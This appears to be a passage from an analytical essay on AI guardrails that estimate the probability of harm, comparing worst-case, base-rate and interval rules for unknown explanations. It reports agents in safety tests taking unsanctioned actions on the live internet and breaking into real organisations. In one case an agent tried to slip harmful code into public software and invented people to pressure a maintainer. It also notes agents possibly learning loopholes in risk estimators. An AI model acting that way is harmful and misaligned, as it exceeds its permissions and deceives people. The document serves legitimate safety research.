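Neither rule helps if the shared folder isn't on the list of explanations. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the true explanation is missing. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only explanations listed are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With enough tosses, heads will at some point lead by 20, and the guardrail will give the first explanation a probability above 99.9%. It will do the same for the second when tails later lead by 20, and it will keep switching as long as the tosses continue. If an action is safe under only one of the explanations, no amount of data will settle whether to approve it.

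### Adding the catch-all to the cautious rules

An obvious fix is to treat the catch-all as one more explanation, with posterior r and chance of harm 1. This multiplies the posteriors of the other explanations by 1 − r.

Under the highest-product rule, the catch-all's product is r × 1 = r. With r = 0.02, this is far above the product for the developer's machine, 0.98 × 0.00055 = 0.00054, so the guardrail uses the catch-all's estimate of 1 and refuses. In general, it refuses whenever r is greater than the highest product among the represented explanations. For the script, it refuses at any r above about 0.00055, while the worst-case rule with averaging allows an r of up to 0.009.

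The repair can also make the guardrail approve a more dangerous request and refuse a safer one, because a safer action has smaller products, which the catch-all's product is more likely to exceed. Let r be 0.005. Suppose a request to restart the server has a 0.009 chance of harm under both represented explanations, and a request to read the server's clock has a 0.00001 chance under both. For the restart, the highest product is 0.995 × 0.9 × 0.009, or about 0.0081. This is above r, so the guardrail uses the estimate of 0.009 and approves. For the clock, the highest product is about 0.000009. The catch-all's product is higher, so the guardrail refuses.

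Under the plausible-set rule, the guardrail refuses every action whenever the catch-all is in the set. If the catch-all is the least probable explanation, the sum in its share is 1, so it is in the set if r is at least α. If it ranks higher, the sum is smaller and a lower r is enough. With two represented explanations, α could be as high as about 0.012. A longer list will contain explanations with much smaller priors, and to cover a true explanation with a prior of 0.001, α has to be below 0.00005. The guardrail can then approve something only if r is also below 0.00005. To be 95% confident that r is that low, engineers would have to check about 60,000 past requests and find no missing explanations.

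The table shows the harm estimate for the script when the guardrail assumes that the catch-all means certain harm. The estimate uses an α of 0.00004 so that the same setting would also work for a longer list.

| Reserved probability r | Averaging | Highest-product rule | Plausible-set rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02098, refuse | 1, refuse | 1, refuse |
| 0.005 | 0.0060, approve | 1, refuse | 1, refuse |
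| 0.0005 | 0.0015, approve | 0.0055, approve | 1, refuse |
| 0.00001 | 0.0010, approve | 0.0055, approve | 0.0055, approve |

When the true explanation is missing, the inequality in Proposition 4.5 still holds while the catch-all stays in the set, but only trivially, because the estimate is 1 and no chance of harm can be higher. With that estimate, the guardrail refuses everything. If the catch-all drops out of the set, the estimate comes from the represented explanations again, and nothing limits how far the true chance of harm can be above it.

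The addition would be useful if the catch-all dropped out when the list was complete and stayed in when it was not. The share-price argument can't ensure this, because it applies to an explanation that gives every possible observation a definite probability, and the catch-all doesn't. An engineer could replace the catch-all with a weighted mixture of many specific explanations, and the argument would work if one of them were true. But these explanations would then be known, and the guardrail could give each its own chance of harm. In the server case, no method of this kind would work from the logs alone, since they look the same for a machine with the shared folder as for a disposable one.

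Overcaution is a problem even without a catch-all. Bengio and colleagues list it first among the open questions in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. An explanation that fits all the data may still wrongly imply that a harmless action is dangerous. They suggest, drawing on an earlier paper, that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

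*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent chooses its own actions, so it is not a guardrail, but it makes decisions in a similar way. It starts with a prior over a set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, and updates the prior with Bayes' rule. Before each action, it selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95%. It then looks for the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

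An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

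Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and one half, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

Under the safety theorem, for any event in a suitable class that has never happened before, the probability that the agent is the first to cause it goes to zero as β approaches 1. The mentor might still cause it. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a world-model that matches reality exactly until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Before the event, no evidence can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes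 the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

By the theorem, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the zero-reward model's prior. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that it would help to have the mentor take every action for a long initial period, because wrong models would lose much of their weight before the agent acted on its own.

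This is a more selective way to assume the worst than a catch-all with u = 1. The zero-reward model for an event counts against an action only if the action would cause that event, so familiar actions can still pass. Actions that would cause harmless new events are also penalized, and the mentor has to try those first. A zero-reward model needs a definite meaning for "worst", so Cohen and Hutter assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the rewards the agent observes stay above some small positive amount.

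The central assumption is that the set of world-models contains the true one, along with the zero-reward version for every event the theorem covers. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set so large that this is easy to accept, such as all world-models that a computer program can approximate in a certain sense. But nobody can compute the posteriors for such a set, and Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only if the set is very simple. A guardrail with two explanations, or even two thousand, doesn't satisfy the assumption.

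The theorem also covers only events whose occurrence follows from what the agent has observed and what it does. The logs are the same whether or not the machine shares a folder with live systems, so "the script empties a live folder" doesn't count as such an event. "The script runs on a server that has been silent for a month" does, and the agent would leave the first such run to the mentor. But if an engineer then runs the script on ten silent servers and nothing goes wrong, there is a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent running the script on the eleventh, which has the shared folder.

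Cohen and Hutter also mention earlier work on agents that always plan for the worst possible return. In 2003, Gaskett found in experiments that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### When it is reasonable to assume the worst

Philosophers and economists have argued about worst-case reasoning for decades, mostly in connection with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls used it in his theory of justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He thought the rule suited only special circumstances. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists Rawls's three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care little about gaining more than the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and the other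 options have possible outcomes they can hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. In his example, you either get $100 or get shot if you choose option A, and you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist if you choose option B. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster doesn't justify precautions.

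The clean-up script meets Rawls's conditions fairly well. Nobody has a reliable figure for u, the benefit is some free disk space, and customers might lose records permanently. An urgent security update for the same server would fail the second condition, because the benefit of installing it is large. Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat is harder to apply. An engineer can judge whether a shared folder is realistic once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can judge the contents of the catch-all, which are unstated by definition. The guardrail has only r, the probability that something is missing.

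The best argument for setting u to 1 is, I think, not about severity at all but about selection.

 

If an agent learns which harmful actions the guardrail underestimates, it may propose those more often, and the missing explanations behind its requests will then be worse than those in a random sample. Bengio and colleagues ask a related question, how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A harm frequency from past cases would be too low for such an agent, but u = 1 would still be an upper bound.

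Irreversible harm is a weaker reason for the rule than it may seem. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because no sharp probabilities are available, from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more attention even when the probabilities are known. In a guardrail, u can express ambiguity aversion, while the harm limit C already expresses how much risk people will accept. If lost records are unrecoverable, the company can lower C instead of raising u to 1, which would treat a severe harm as a likely one. Lowering C from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the script's break-even harm rate from 0.451 to 0.001, so the guardrail refuses unless the missing explanations are almost all harmless.

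Some precautions don't involve u or C. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's principle and argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, using various navigation practices as examples. On the server, the agent could move the old files to a recovery folder for three months instead of deleting them, so most mistakes could be undone whatever the true explanation is.

### Objections to planning for the worst

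In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) describes a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome in Chicago is death, while the worst in New York is a poor job. Maximin therefore recommends New York, however safe the plane is and however good the Chicago job. Someone who followed the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi argues that the basic mistake is to let behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely disaster, no matter how small its probability. He grants that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where maximising expected utility would give roughly the same results.

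This objection applies to the plausible-set rule with a catch-all. Once r reaches α, the estimate jumps to 1, whether r is 0.0001 or 0.5. The worst-case rule with averaging is less exposed to the objection because it weights the catch-all by r, so the total falls towards p as r falls towards zero. A follower of Harsanyi could accept this calculation and still reject u = 1 as a poor estimate, since some of the missing explanations are surely harmless.

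Sunstein also discusses the objection that maximin is trivial under Rawls's conditions, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if they gave up almost nothing to do so. The hard cases are those in which precaution requires a large sacrifice, and there the second condition fails. Another objection is that only someone infinitely risk-averse would choose maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection when people can't assign probabilities, because it assumes that they can. But he accepts a version of it for what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know that a probability lies within some range. Maximin could then require them to eliminate a harm even if every probability in the range is small.

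Some economists, including Milton Friedman, say that people always have probabilities, because their choices can be read as implying them. For example, an engineer who lets the script run with r = 0.02 is acting as if u were at most 0.451. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, which doesn't give anyone good grounds for the numbers. The engineer's approval likewise shows what she was willing to bet on, but it isn't evidence that u is at most 0.451.

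Sunstein is more worried about the expense of maximin. A society that faces many possible catastrophes and spends whatever it takes to eliminate the first may have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90% likely. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that risks lie on all sides, so consistently guarding against all of them would forbid every step, including doing nothing. A guardrail with r above C refuses every step, and it avoids the contradiction only because it doesn't count the harm that a refusal can cause.

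Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophe adds to the expected loss. In the 2024 article he concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the cautious choice doesn't involve very large losses. People can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing the probabilities.

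A guardrail that has an estimate of r faces bounded uncertainty, because the total must lie between its values at u = 0 and u = 1. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis here, which can settle the decision when the whole range is on one side of the limit. With r = 0.005, the whole range is below the limit, so a guardrail using the worst-case rule approves the script without an estimate of u. With r = 0.02, the limit falls inside the range, and the guardrail refuses the script even though it would be acceptable at any u up to 0.451. Evidence that most of the missing situations are harmless would be a good reason to overrule that refusal.

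## Giving an unknown explanation a base rate of harm

The obvious place to look for such evidence is the record of comparable cases. The base-rate rule takes a frequency of harm, b, from that record and sets u = b. The total becomes

total harm = (1 − r)p + rb,

and the guardrail approves an action if

p ≤ (C − rb)/(1 − r).

With C = 0.01 and r = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.009/0.98, or about 0.0092, for a base rate of 0.05, and about 0.0101 for a base rate of 0.005. The clean-up script passes either way, because its break-even harm rate is 0.451. The exact base rate matters more for actions closer to the limit. Suppose the agent also asks to upgrade the server's operating system, and p for the upgrade is 0.007. The represented explanations then account for 0.00686 of the limit, so the break-even rate is 0.00314/0.02, or about 0.157. Engineers therefore need to know whether unknown explanations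 for the upgrade lead to harm more or less than about 16% of the time.

Subtracting C from the cutoff shows how the base rate changes the guardrail's strictness:

cutoff − C = r(C − b)/(1 − r).

The difference is positive whenever b is below C, so a low base rate makes the guardrail more permissive than having no catch-all. Setting b = 0 raises the cutoff only from 0.01 to 0.0102 when r = 0.02, but would double it to 0.02 when r = 0.5.

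If b is accurate, this is the right result, because the unknown situations are safer on average than the limit requires. Still, it is odd that the possibility of an unknown explanation can make a guardrail approve an action it would otherwise refuse. Engineers who don't want this can require both p and the total to be at most C, which has the same effect as raising b to C whenever b is lower.

### The base rate hidden in leaving out the reserve

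A guardrail can also drop r and rescale the probabilities of the represented explanations so that they add up to one. The estimate is then p, which equals (1 − r)p + ru only if u = p (for any r above zero). Rescaling therefore implicitly assumes that unknown explanations are exactly as dangerous as the represented ones are on average, with a harm rate of 0.1% for the script and 0.7% for the upgrade. When a second month of silence lowers the script's p to about 0.07%, the assumed value of u falls too, although the silence is no evidence against a shared folder.

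Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, identifies an assumption that would justify dropping the reserve. Someone who chooses between decisions by expected utility, the probability-weighted value of their possible outcomes, must also assign each decision a utility for the case where something unforeseen happens. Bordley's Assumption 0 makes that utility the same for every decision. The unforeseen event then adds the same amount to each decision's expected utility, so leaving it out doesn't change which decision is best.

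For a guardrail, Assumption 0 means that approving and refusing are equally good if the catch-all is true. If the harm limit marks the point where the two are equally good, this amounts to setting u = C. The cutoff is then C, so the decisions are the same as with u = p. But the two are not equally good if the server has a shared folder, because approving the script deletes customers' files and refusing it doesn't. Bordley thinks Assumption 0 is often inadequate.

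Bordley replaces Assumption 0 with the assumption that a decision has the same utility in an unforeseen event as in similar foreseen events. He ranks the characteristics that determine a decision's utility by importance, meaning how much the utility can vary across the values each characteristic takes among the foreseen events. To classify an unforeseen event, the analyst looks for foreseen events that match it on every characteristic. If there are none, the analyst drops the least important remaining characteristic and tries again until something matches. The unforeseen event gets the average utility of the matching events. If nothing matches even on the most important characteristic, Bordley goes back to Assumption 0.

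The server is a hard test for this method. The disposable machine and the developer's machine differ in whether anyone still uses them, but both are isolated, so "has a live connection" has the same value for both and ranks last. The machine with the shared folder is unused and connected, so neither explanation matches it fully. The analyst ignores the connection and matches the machine to the disposable one, which gives it a 0.0005 chance of harm when the true figure is 0.8.

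Averaging also limits u, because an average of the represented explanations can't exceed the highest of them, which for the script is 0.0055. Even if the whole reserve got that value, the total would be only 0.00109. Because 0.0055 is below C, adding the reserve in this way would make the guardrail slightly more permissive.

The method does better if the list contains at least one explanation with the dangerous feature. Suppose an engineer adds "the machine sends nightly backups to a live system", with a 0.3 chance of harm from the script. Connection to a live system now makes the largest difference to the outcome, so it ranks first, and the shared folder matches the backup machine. The folder's estimate rises to 0.3, which is still too low but high enough to matter. Bordley admits in a footnote that there are obvious counterexamples to the idea that shared characteristics determine the utility,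 but calls it "not an unreasonable rule of thumb".

### Which cases to count

Past cases can show whether unknown explanations are about as dangerous as represented ones. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 approved actions, and investigators have found out what was going on in each. Twenty of the actions caused harm, a frequency of 0.002. In 50 cases every represented explanation proved wrong, and 10 of those actions caused harm, a frequency of 0.2. The other 9,950 actions also caused harm 10 times, a frequency of about 0.001. If unknown explanations were no more dangerous than represented ones, we would expect about 0.05 harmful outcomes in the 50 cases instead of 10.

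The upgrade shows how much the choice of frequency matters. Nobody remembers this server, so we keep r at 0.02, although explanations were missing in only 0.5% of the recorded cases.

| Cases counted | Base rate b | Total harm for the upgrade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approved actions | 0.002 | 0.0069 | approve |
| Actions where every represented explanation was wrong | 0.2 | 0.0109 | refuse |

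In the formula, u should be 0.2, because it applies only to cases in which the catch-all is true. The overall frequency of 0.002 combines the ordinary cases (0.995 × 0.001) with the catch-all cases (0.005 × 0.2). A guardrail that uses 0.002 for u therefore counts the ordinary cases twice, once in p and again in u.

This doesn't fully settle which cases to count, because the 50 cases include many kinds of action. Every case belongs to many groups with different frequencies of harm, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose 25 of the 50 actions changed something on a machine and 9 of these caused harm, while the other 25 only read data and 1 caused harm. For the upgrade, 9 in 25, or 0.36, is a better base rate than 0.2, and for a request to list files, 0.04 is better. A narrower group might be changes to servers that nobody remembers, but the record might contain only three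 of those, too few for a reliable rate.

There is no general rule for how far to narrow the group. Engineers can sensibly separate cases by features they have some reason to think affect harm, and stop before the groups get too small. The guardrail can also combine a small group with a larger one. If engineers treat the broad rate of 0.2 as worth ten earlier cases, and the three forgotten servers came through unharmed, the estimate is 2/13, or about 0.154. That is just below the upgrade's break-even rate, so the decision depends on whether engineers can justify counting the broad rate as ten cases rather than twelve. Even with 10 harmful cases out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.10 to 0.34, which is a reason to consider a range of base rates.

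A company is also unlikely to investigate all 10,000 actions. Suppose explanations were missing in 200 cases, of which 10 were harmful. Investigators found all 10 harmful cases, because someone complained, but only 40 of the 190 harmless ones. They would report that 10 of 50 cases were harmful, or 0.2, which is four times the true u of 10 in 200, or 0.05. They would also underestimate how often explanations are missing, reporting 50 in 10,000 instead of 200.

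These two errors cancel if the guardrail takes both figures from the same record. The product ru is 0.001 either way, because it is the share of all actions that caused harm under an explanation nobody had listed. For a typical action, the guardrail could use this share directly instead of estimating r and u separately. But if r is 0.02 from a random audit and b is 0.2 from incident reports, the product is 0.004, and the guardrail refuses the upgrade, whose total should have been about 0.0079.

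Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations shows the same problem in real data. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000. A guardrail that relied on the prompts' false statement about internet access would instead need to divide by the number of runs in which the statement was false, which the review doesn't report. Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident, involving one more run, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. Seven runs out of 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the earlier rate. Most of the difference comes from the larger group, which includes many tests and training tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

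### When no case has caused harm

If the list was wrong in ten past cases and none led to harm, the observed rate is 0/10, and the base-rate rule would put the chance of harm at zero. But ten harmless cases don't show that unknown explanations are always harmless. The oldest remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next case is harmful at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless cases, or 1/12 after ten. The rule assumes that every harm rate between 0 and 1 was equally probable before the first case.

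Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain the well-known objection that Laplace's rule gives zero probability to an exception never occurring. After ten harmless cases, the rule gives only an even chance that the next eleven will all be harmless, which many people find much too low. In 1932 Haldane suggested giving the possibility of no exceptions its own probability. If that probability starts at one half, and the other half is spread evenly over all the rates as in Laplace's rule, the chance that the next case is harmful after n harmless cases is 1/(n + 2)². After ten harmless cases this is 1/144, and the chance that the next eleven are all harmless rises to 23/24.

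For any starting probability q of "never", Wagenmakers and colleagues give the corrected formula

(1 − q) / [(n + 2)(nq + 1)].

With q = 0.1, ten harmless cases give an estimate of 0.0375, about five times as high as with q = 0.5. So the prior still has a large effect on the estimate when there are few cases.

Another approach is to rule out harm rates that the record makes implausible. If the true rate is u, the chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which this chance is 5%, so any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For small u, (1 − u)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵘ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

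| Harmless cases n | Laplace's rule | Haldane's variant, q = 0.5 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.0069 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.00037 | 0.058 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.00001 | 0.0099 |

The upgrade would pass after one harmless case with Haldane's variant, after five with Laplace's rule and after 18 with the upper bound. The count n includes only cases in which every represented explanation was wrong. Ordinary harmless outcomes may lower r, but they don't count toward this estimate of u.

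Haldane's variant suits a claim that may well have no exceptions, such as a possible law of nature or the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It suits a catch-all less well, because "no explanation missing from the list ever leads to harm" is almost certainly false. The shared folder is a counterexample, and engineers can easily think of others. The first harmful case also makes the estimate jump. After 50 harmless cases Haldane's variant gives 0.00037, but if the 51st is harmful, "never" is ruled out and the estimate becomes 2/53, or 0.038, about a hundred times higher.

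Laplace's rule has the opposite weakness, because its starting estimate of one half is probably too high for most actions. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a version with an adjustable parameter α, in which the estimate is 1/(n + α + 1). With α = 9, the estimate starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after ten harmless cases. Engineers would have to justify their choice of α. The upper bound needs no prior and is reasonable when approving a dangerous action is much worse than refusing a safe one.

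All these formulas assume independent cases with the same harm rate, so ten upgrades on one server should count as little more than one case.

### What the record leaves out

A record of approved actions contains no outcomes for the actions the guardrail refused. If the guardrail refused the most dangerous ones, the recorded harm rate is lower than the rate for requests in general. The recorded rate may still be about right for a new request that closely resembles the approved ones, but it is poor evidence about anything the guardrail has always refused.

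This can make the base rate unstable. With b = 0.2 and r = 0.02, the cutoff is about 0.0061, so the guardrail stops approving upgrades and similar actions. The next year's record therefore contains only milder actions. Suppose the list was wrong in 50 of these cases too, and only 2 led to harm. The base rate falls to 0.04, the cutoff rises to 0.0094, and the guardrail starts approving upgrades again, even though the unknown situations are as dangerous as before.

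One remedy is to test a random one in twenty refused actions on a copy of the system and count each result twenty times. This only works if the copy includes whatever makes the action harmful. If a copy of the server lacks the live folder, the script will look safe. Investigators could instead examine a sample of refused requests and judge what would have happened, which is slower but might uncover the folder.

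Harm that appears late also lowers the recorded frequency. Suppose harm takes three months to show, and 10 of the 50 cases in which the list was wrong are from the last three months. All 10 known harmful cases are older. If the company leaves out the recent cases until their outcomes are known, the base rate is 10/40, or 0.25, instead of 0.2.

In Anthropic's case, the delay was longer. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and it reports that neither had noticed the break-in. A record based on complaints would have shown no harm in 141,006 runs. The 3/n formula would have given an upper bound of about 2.1 per 100,000, half the 4.3 per 100,000 that the review found. The formula accounts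 for chance in a small sample, but it is valid only if every case recorded as harmless was in fact harmless.

### Frequencies from safety tests

Deliberate tests avoid some of these gaps, because researchers can read everything an agent did. But test conditions may differ from those in which a company uses the agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to slip harmful code into publicly used software. It invented several people to press one of the software's maintainers to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

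Ten in 122 is about 8.2%. With that as the base rate for the upgrade, the total would be 0.0085 and the guardrail would approve. But the figure combines very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35, or about 3%. The other five models produced none in 44 attempts between them, which gives an upper bound of about 7%. With the Mythos 5 rate as b, the guardrail would refuse the upgrade.

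The frequency also depends on what counts as harm and what counts as a case. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, so if only actual harm counts, the frequency is 0 in 122. A guardrail also checks individual actions, while AISI's figure is for whole runs with many steps. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, so if each of the 122 runs had contained 500 actions (a made-up figure), the frequency would be 19 in 61,000, or about 0.03%.

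The ten runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one agent. The ten runs therefore provide less information about the next one than ten independent runs would.

The figure is hard to use elsewhere mainly because of how AISI set up the test. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. This may have made the agent more likely to break them, though agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

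Anthropic's experiments suggest how much such conditions matter. In a simulated hacking task whose only solution was off limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that the cyber classifiers of one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. It says that building tests representative of a system's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

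To adjust a test frequency for deployment, engineers need results both with and without each condition that differs. The classifiers were off in all of AISI's runs, so engineers can't use the 8.2% to estimate the frequency with them on. AISI cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is outside its tests. Its later tests also have different conditions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has since restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests.

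## Keeping an interval and turning it into a decision

Engineers who want a base rate for the operating-system upgrade could take 0.03 from one AI model's test results or 0.21 from another's, but may have no good reason to prefer either. Under the interval rule, they instead let u range over every value they consider possible and calculate the total at both ends of that range.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a case in which a range seems the natural answer, though he argues against using one. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics about such bags, so any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste looks made up, and answering "between 10% and 80%" looks more honest. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin. A guardrail has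 similarly thin evidence when it has to estimate the harm from an explanation that nobody has stated.

If engineers know nothing about u, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The total, (1 − r)p + ru, rises with u, so it lies in the interval

[(1 − r)p, (1 − r)p + r].

For the clean-up script, with r = 0.02 and p = 0.001, this is [0.00098, 0.02098]. Its width is always r.

Statisticians call this ε-contamination. It mixes a trusted distribution P with an arbitrary distribution Q to give (1 − ε)P + εQ. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) credits the model to Peter Huber, who used it for data in which a small share of the observations may come from an unknown source. For the guardrail, ε is r, P is the prediction averaged over the represented explanations, and Q is whatever would follow if none of them were true. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local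 Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the set of possible mixtures by its corners, where Q puts all its weight on a single outcome. If the guardrail only distinguishes harm from no harm, the set has two corners, which are the ends of the interval.

Other statisticians contaminate a prior instead of the data. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) lists several such studies, including one by Berger and Berliner from 1986. These studies allow different choices of Q, and a guardrail can use partial knowledge by restricting Q. If engineers can use past cases, like those behind a base rate, to defend a range for u of 0.005 to 0.2, the script's interval shrinks to [0.00108, 0.00498]. The whole interval is below the limit of 0.01, so the guardrail can approve the script without anyone settling on a value for u.

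This assumes r is known, and a careful range for u helps little if r is a guess. If r could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 and u keeps the same range, the interval becomes [0.00104, 0.01095], which contains the limit.

### Rules for choosing within the interval

The upgrade, with p = 0.007, is a harder case. With r back at 0.02 and u between 0.005 and 0.2, its interval is [0.00696, 0.01086], which contains the limit. The upgrade is acceptable at some values in the interval and not at others, so the guardrail needs another rule to decide.

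One approach is to use the upper end of the interval. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the general version in 1989. It calculates each option's lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities, then picks the option for which this is highest. A guardrail with a harm limit does the equivalent by comparing the highest total with C. If u can be anything from 0 to 1, the highest total is (1 − r)p + r. This is the worst-case rule, so the arguments for and against maximin apply unchanged. With the narrower range, the approach becomes the base-rate rule with b = 0.2.

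The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that puts a weight λ on the bad end and 1 − λ on the good one. For the full range,

(1 − λ)(1 − r)p + λ[(1 − r)p + r] = (1 − r)p + λr.

This is the ordinary total with u = λ. A guardrail with λ = 0.3 therefore makes the same decisions as one whose designers believe u is 0.3, even though Hurwicz's weight λ expresses pessimism and u is an estimate of how often missing explanations lead to harm. The guardrail approves the script if λ is at most 0.451, the break-even rate from before. With u between 0.005 and 0.2, the weighted value of u is 0.005 + 0.195λ, and the guardrail approves the upgrade if λ is at most about 0.78.

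| Rule | Script, u from 0 to 1 | Script, u from 0.005 to 0.2 | Upgrade, u from 0.005 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end | 0.02098, refuse | 0.00498, approve | 0.01086, refuse |
| Hurwicz, λ = 0.5 | 0.01098, refuse | 0.00303, approve | 0.00891, approve |
| Levi or Walley | either | approve | either |

Elga objects to the case λ = 0.5, which he calls the midpoint rule. Someone whose probability for toothpaste runs from 10% to 80% would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste at exactly $45. If the evidence is too thin for an exact probability, it is odd for it to determine an exact price. Engineers face the same objection if they refuse to set u to 0.5 because nothing supports that figure, then adopt a rule that makes the guardrail act as if u were 0.5.

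In a later correction, Elga adds that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss had shown that someone who follows it may bet in a way that fits no precise probabilities. A guardrail can have this problem if it checks for several kinds of harm. Suppose it checks separately for lost data and for an outage, and no action causes both. With λ = 0.5 and the full range, the catch-all adds 0.01 to the chance of each harm. It should then add 0.02 to the chance of one or the other, but it adds only 0.01. So a Hurwicz weight is equivalent to a point estimate for a single definition of harm, but may be incoherent across several.

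The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley allowed more than one option to be permissible. On Levi's rule, as Elga reports it, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one probability in the set and also meets some conditions that depend on the chooser's values. On maximality, the best known of several rules Walley discussed, an option is permissible unless some other option is better under every probability in the set. The two rules agree when the only options are to approve and to refuse and Levi's extra conditions exclude neither. For the upgrade, both rules permit either answer.

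Levi's rule and Walley's rule can disagree about a third option. Suppose harm from the script would cost $100,000 and a refusal wastes $1,000, which is why the limit is 0.01. Moving the old files to a recovery folder costs $600 and halves the expected damage. This is cheaper than refusing if the total probability of harm is below 0.008, and cheaper than running the script as it is if the total is above 0.012. It is never the cheapest of the three, so Levi's rule excludes it. Walley's rule permits it because neither alternative is cheaper over the whole interval from 0.00098 to 0.02098. People often choose such compromises when they can't narrow the range.

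### Passing the open cases to a reviewer

If both answers are permissible, the guardrail can escalate the action. If u ranges from u₁ to u₂, the guardrail escalates when p is between (C − ru₂)/(1 − r) and (C − ru₁)/(1 − r).

With r = 0.02 and u between 0.005 and 0.2, the cutoffs are about 0.0061 and 0.0101, so the upgrade goes to a reviewer. The gap between the cutoffs is r(u₂ − u₁)/(1 − r), which grows with the reserved probability and the width of the range of u. If u can be anything from 0 to 1, the lower cutoff is below zero. The guardrail then never approves anything on its own and sends every request with p up to about 0.0102 to a reviewer, including a request to read the server's clock.

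Escalation is useful only if the reviewer can get information that the guardrail lacks. For example, she may discover the shared folder within a minute by listing the machines that have it open or phoning the team that set up the server. If she sees only the same label and logs, she has the same interval, and any decision she makes relies on a guess about u.

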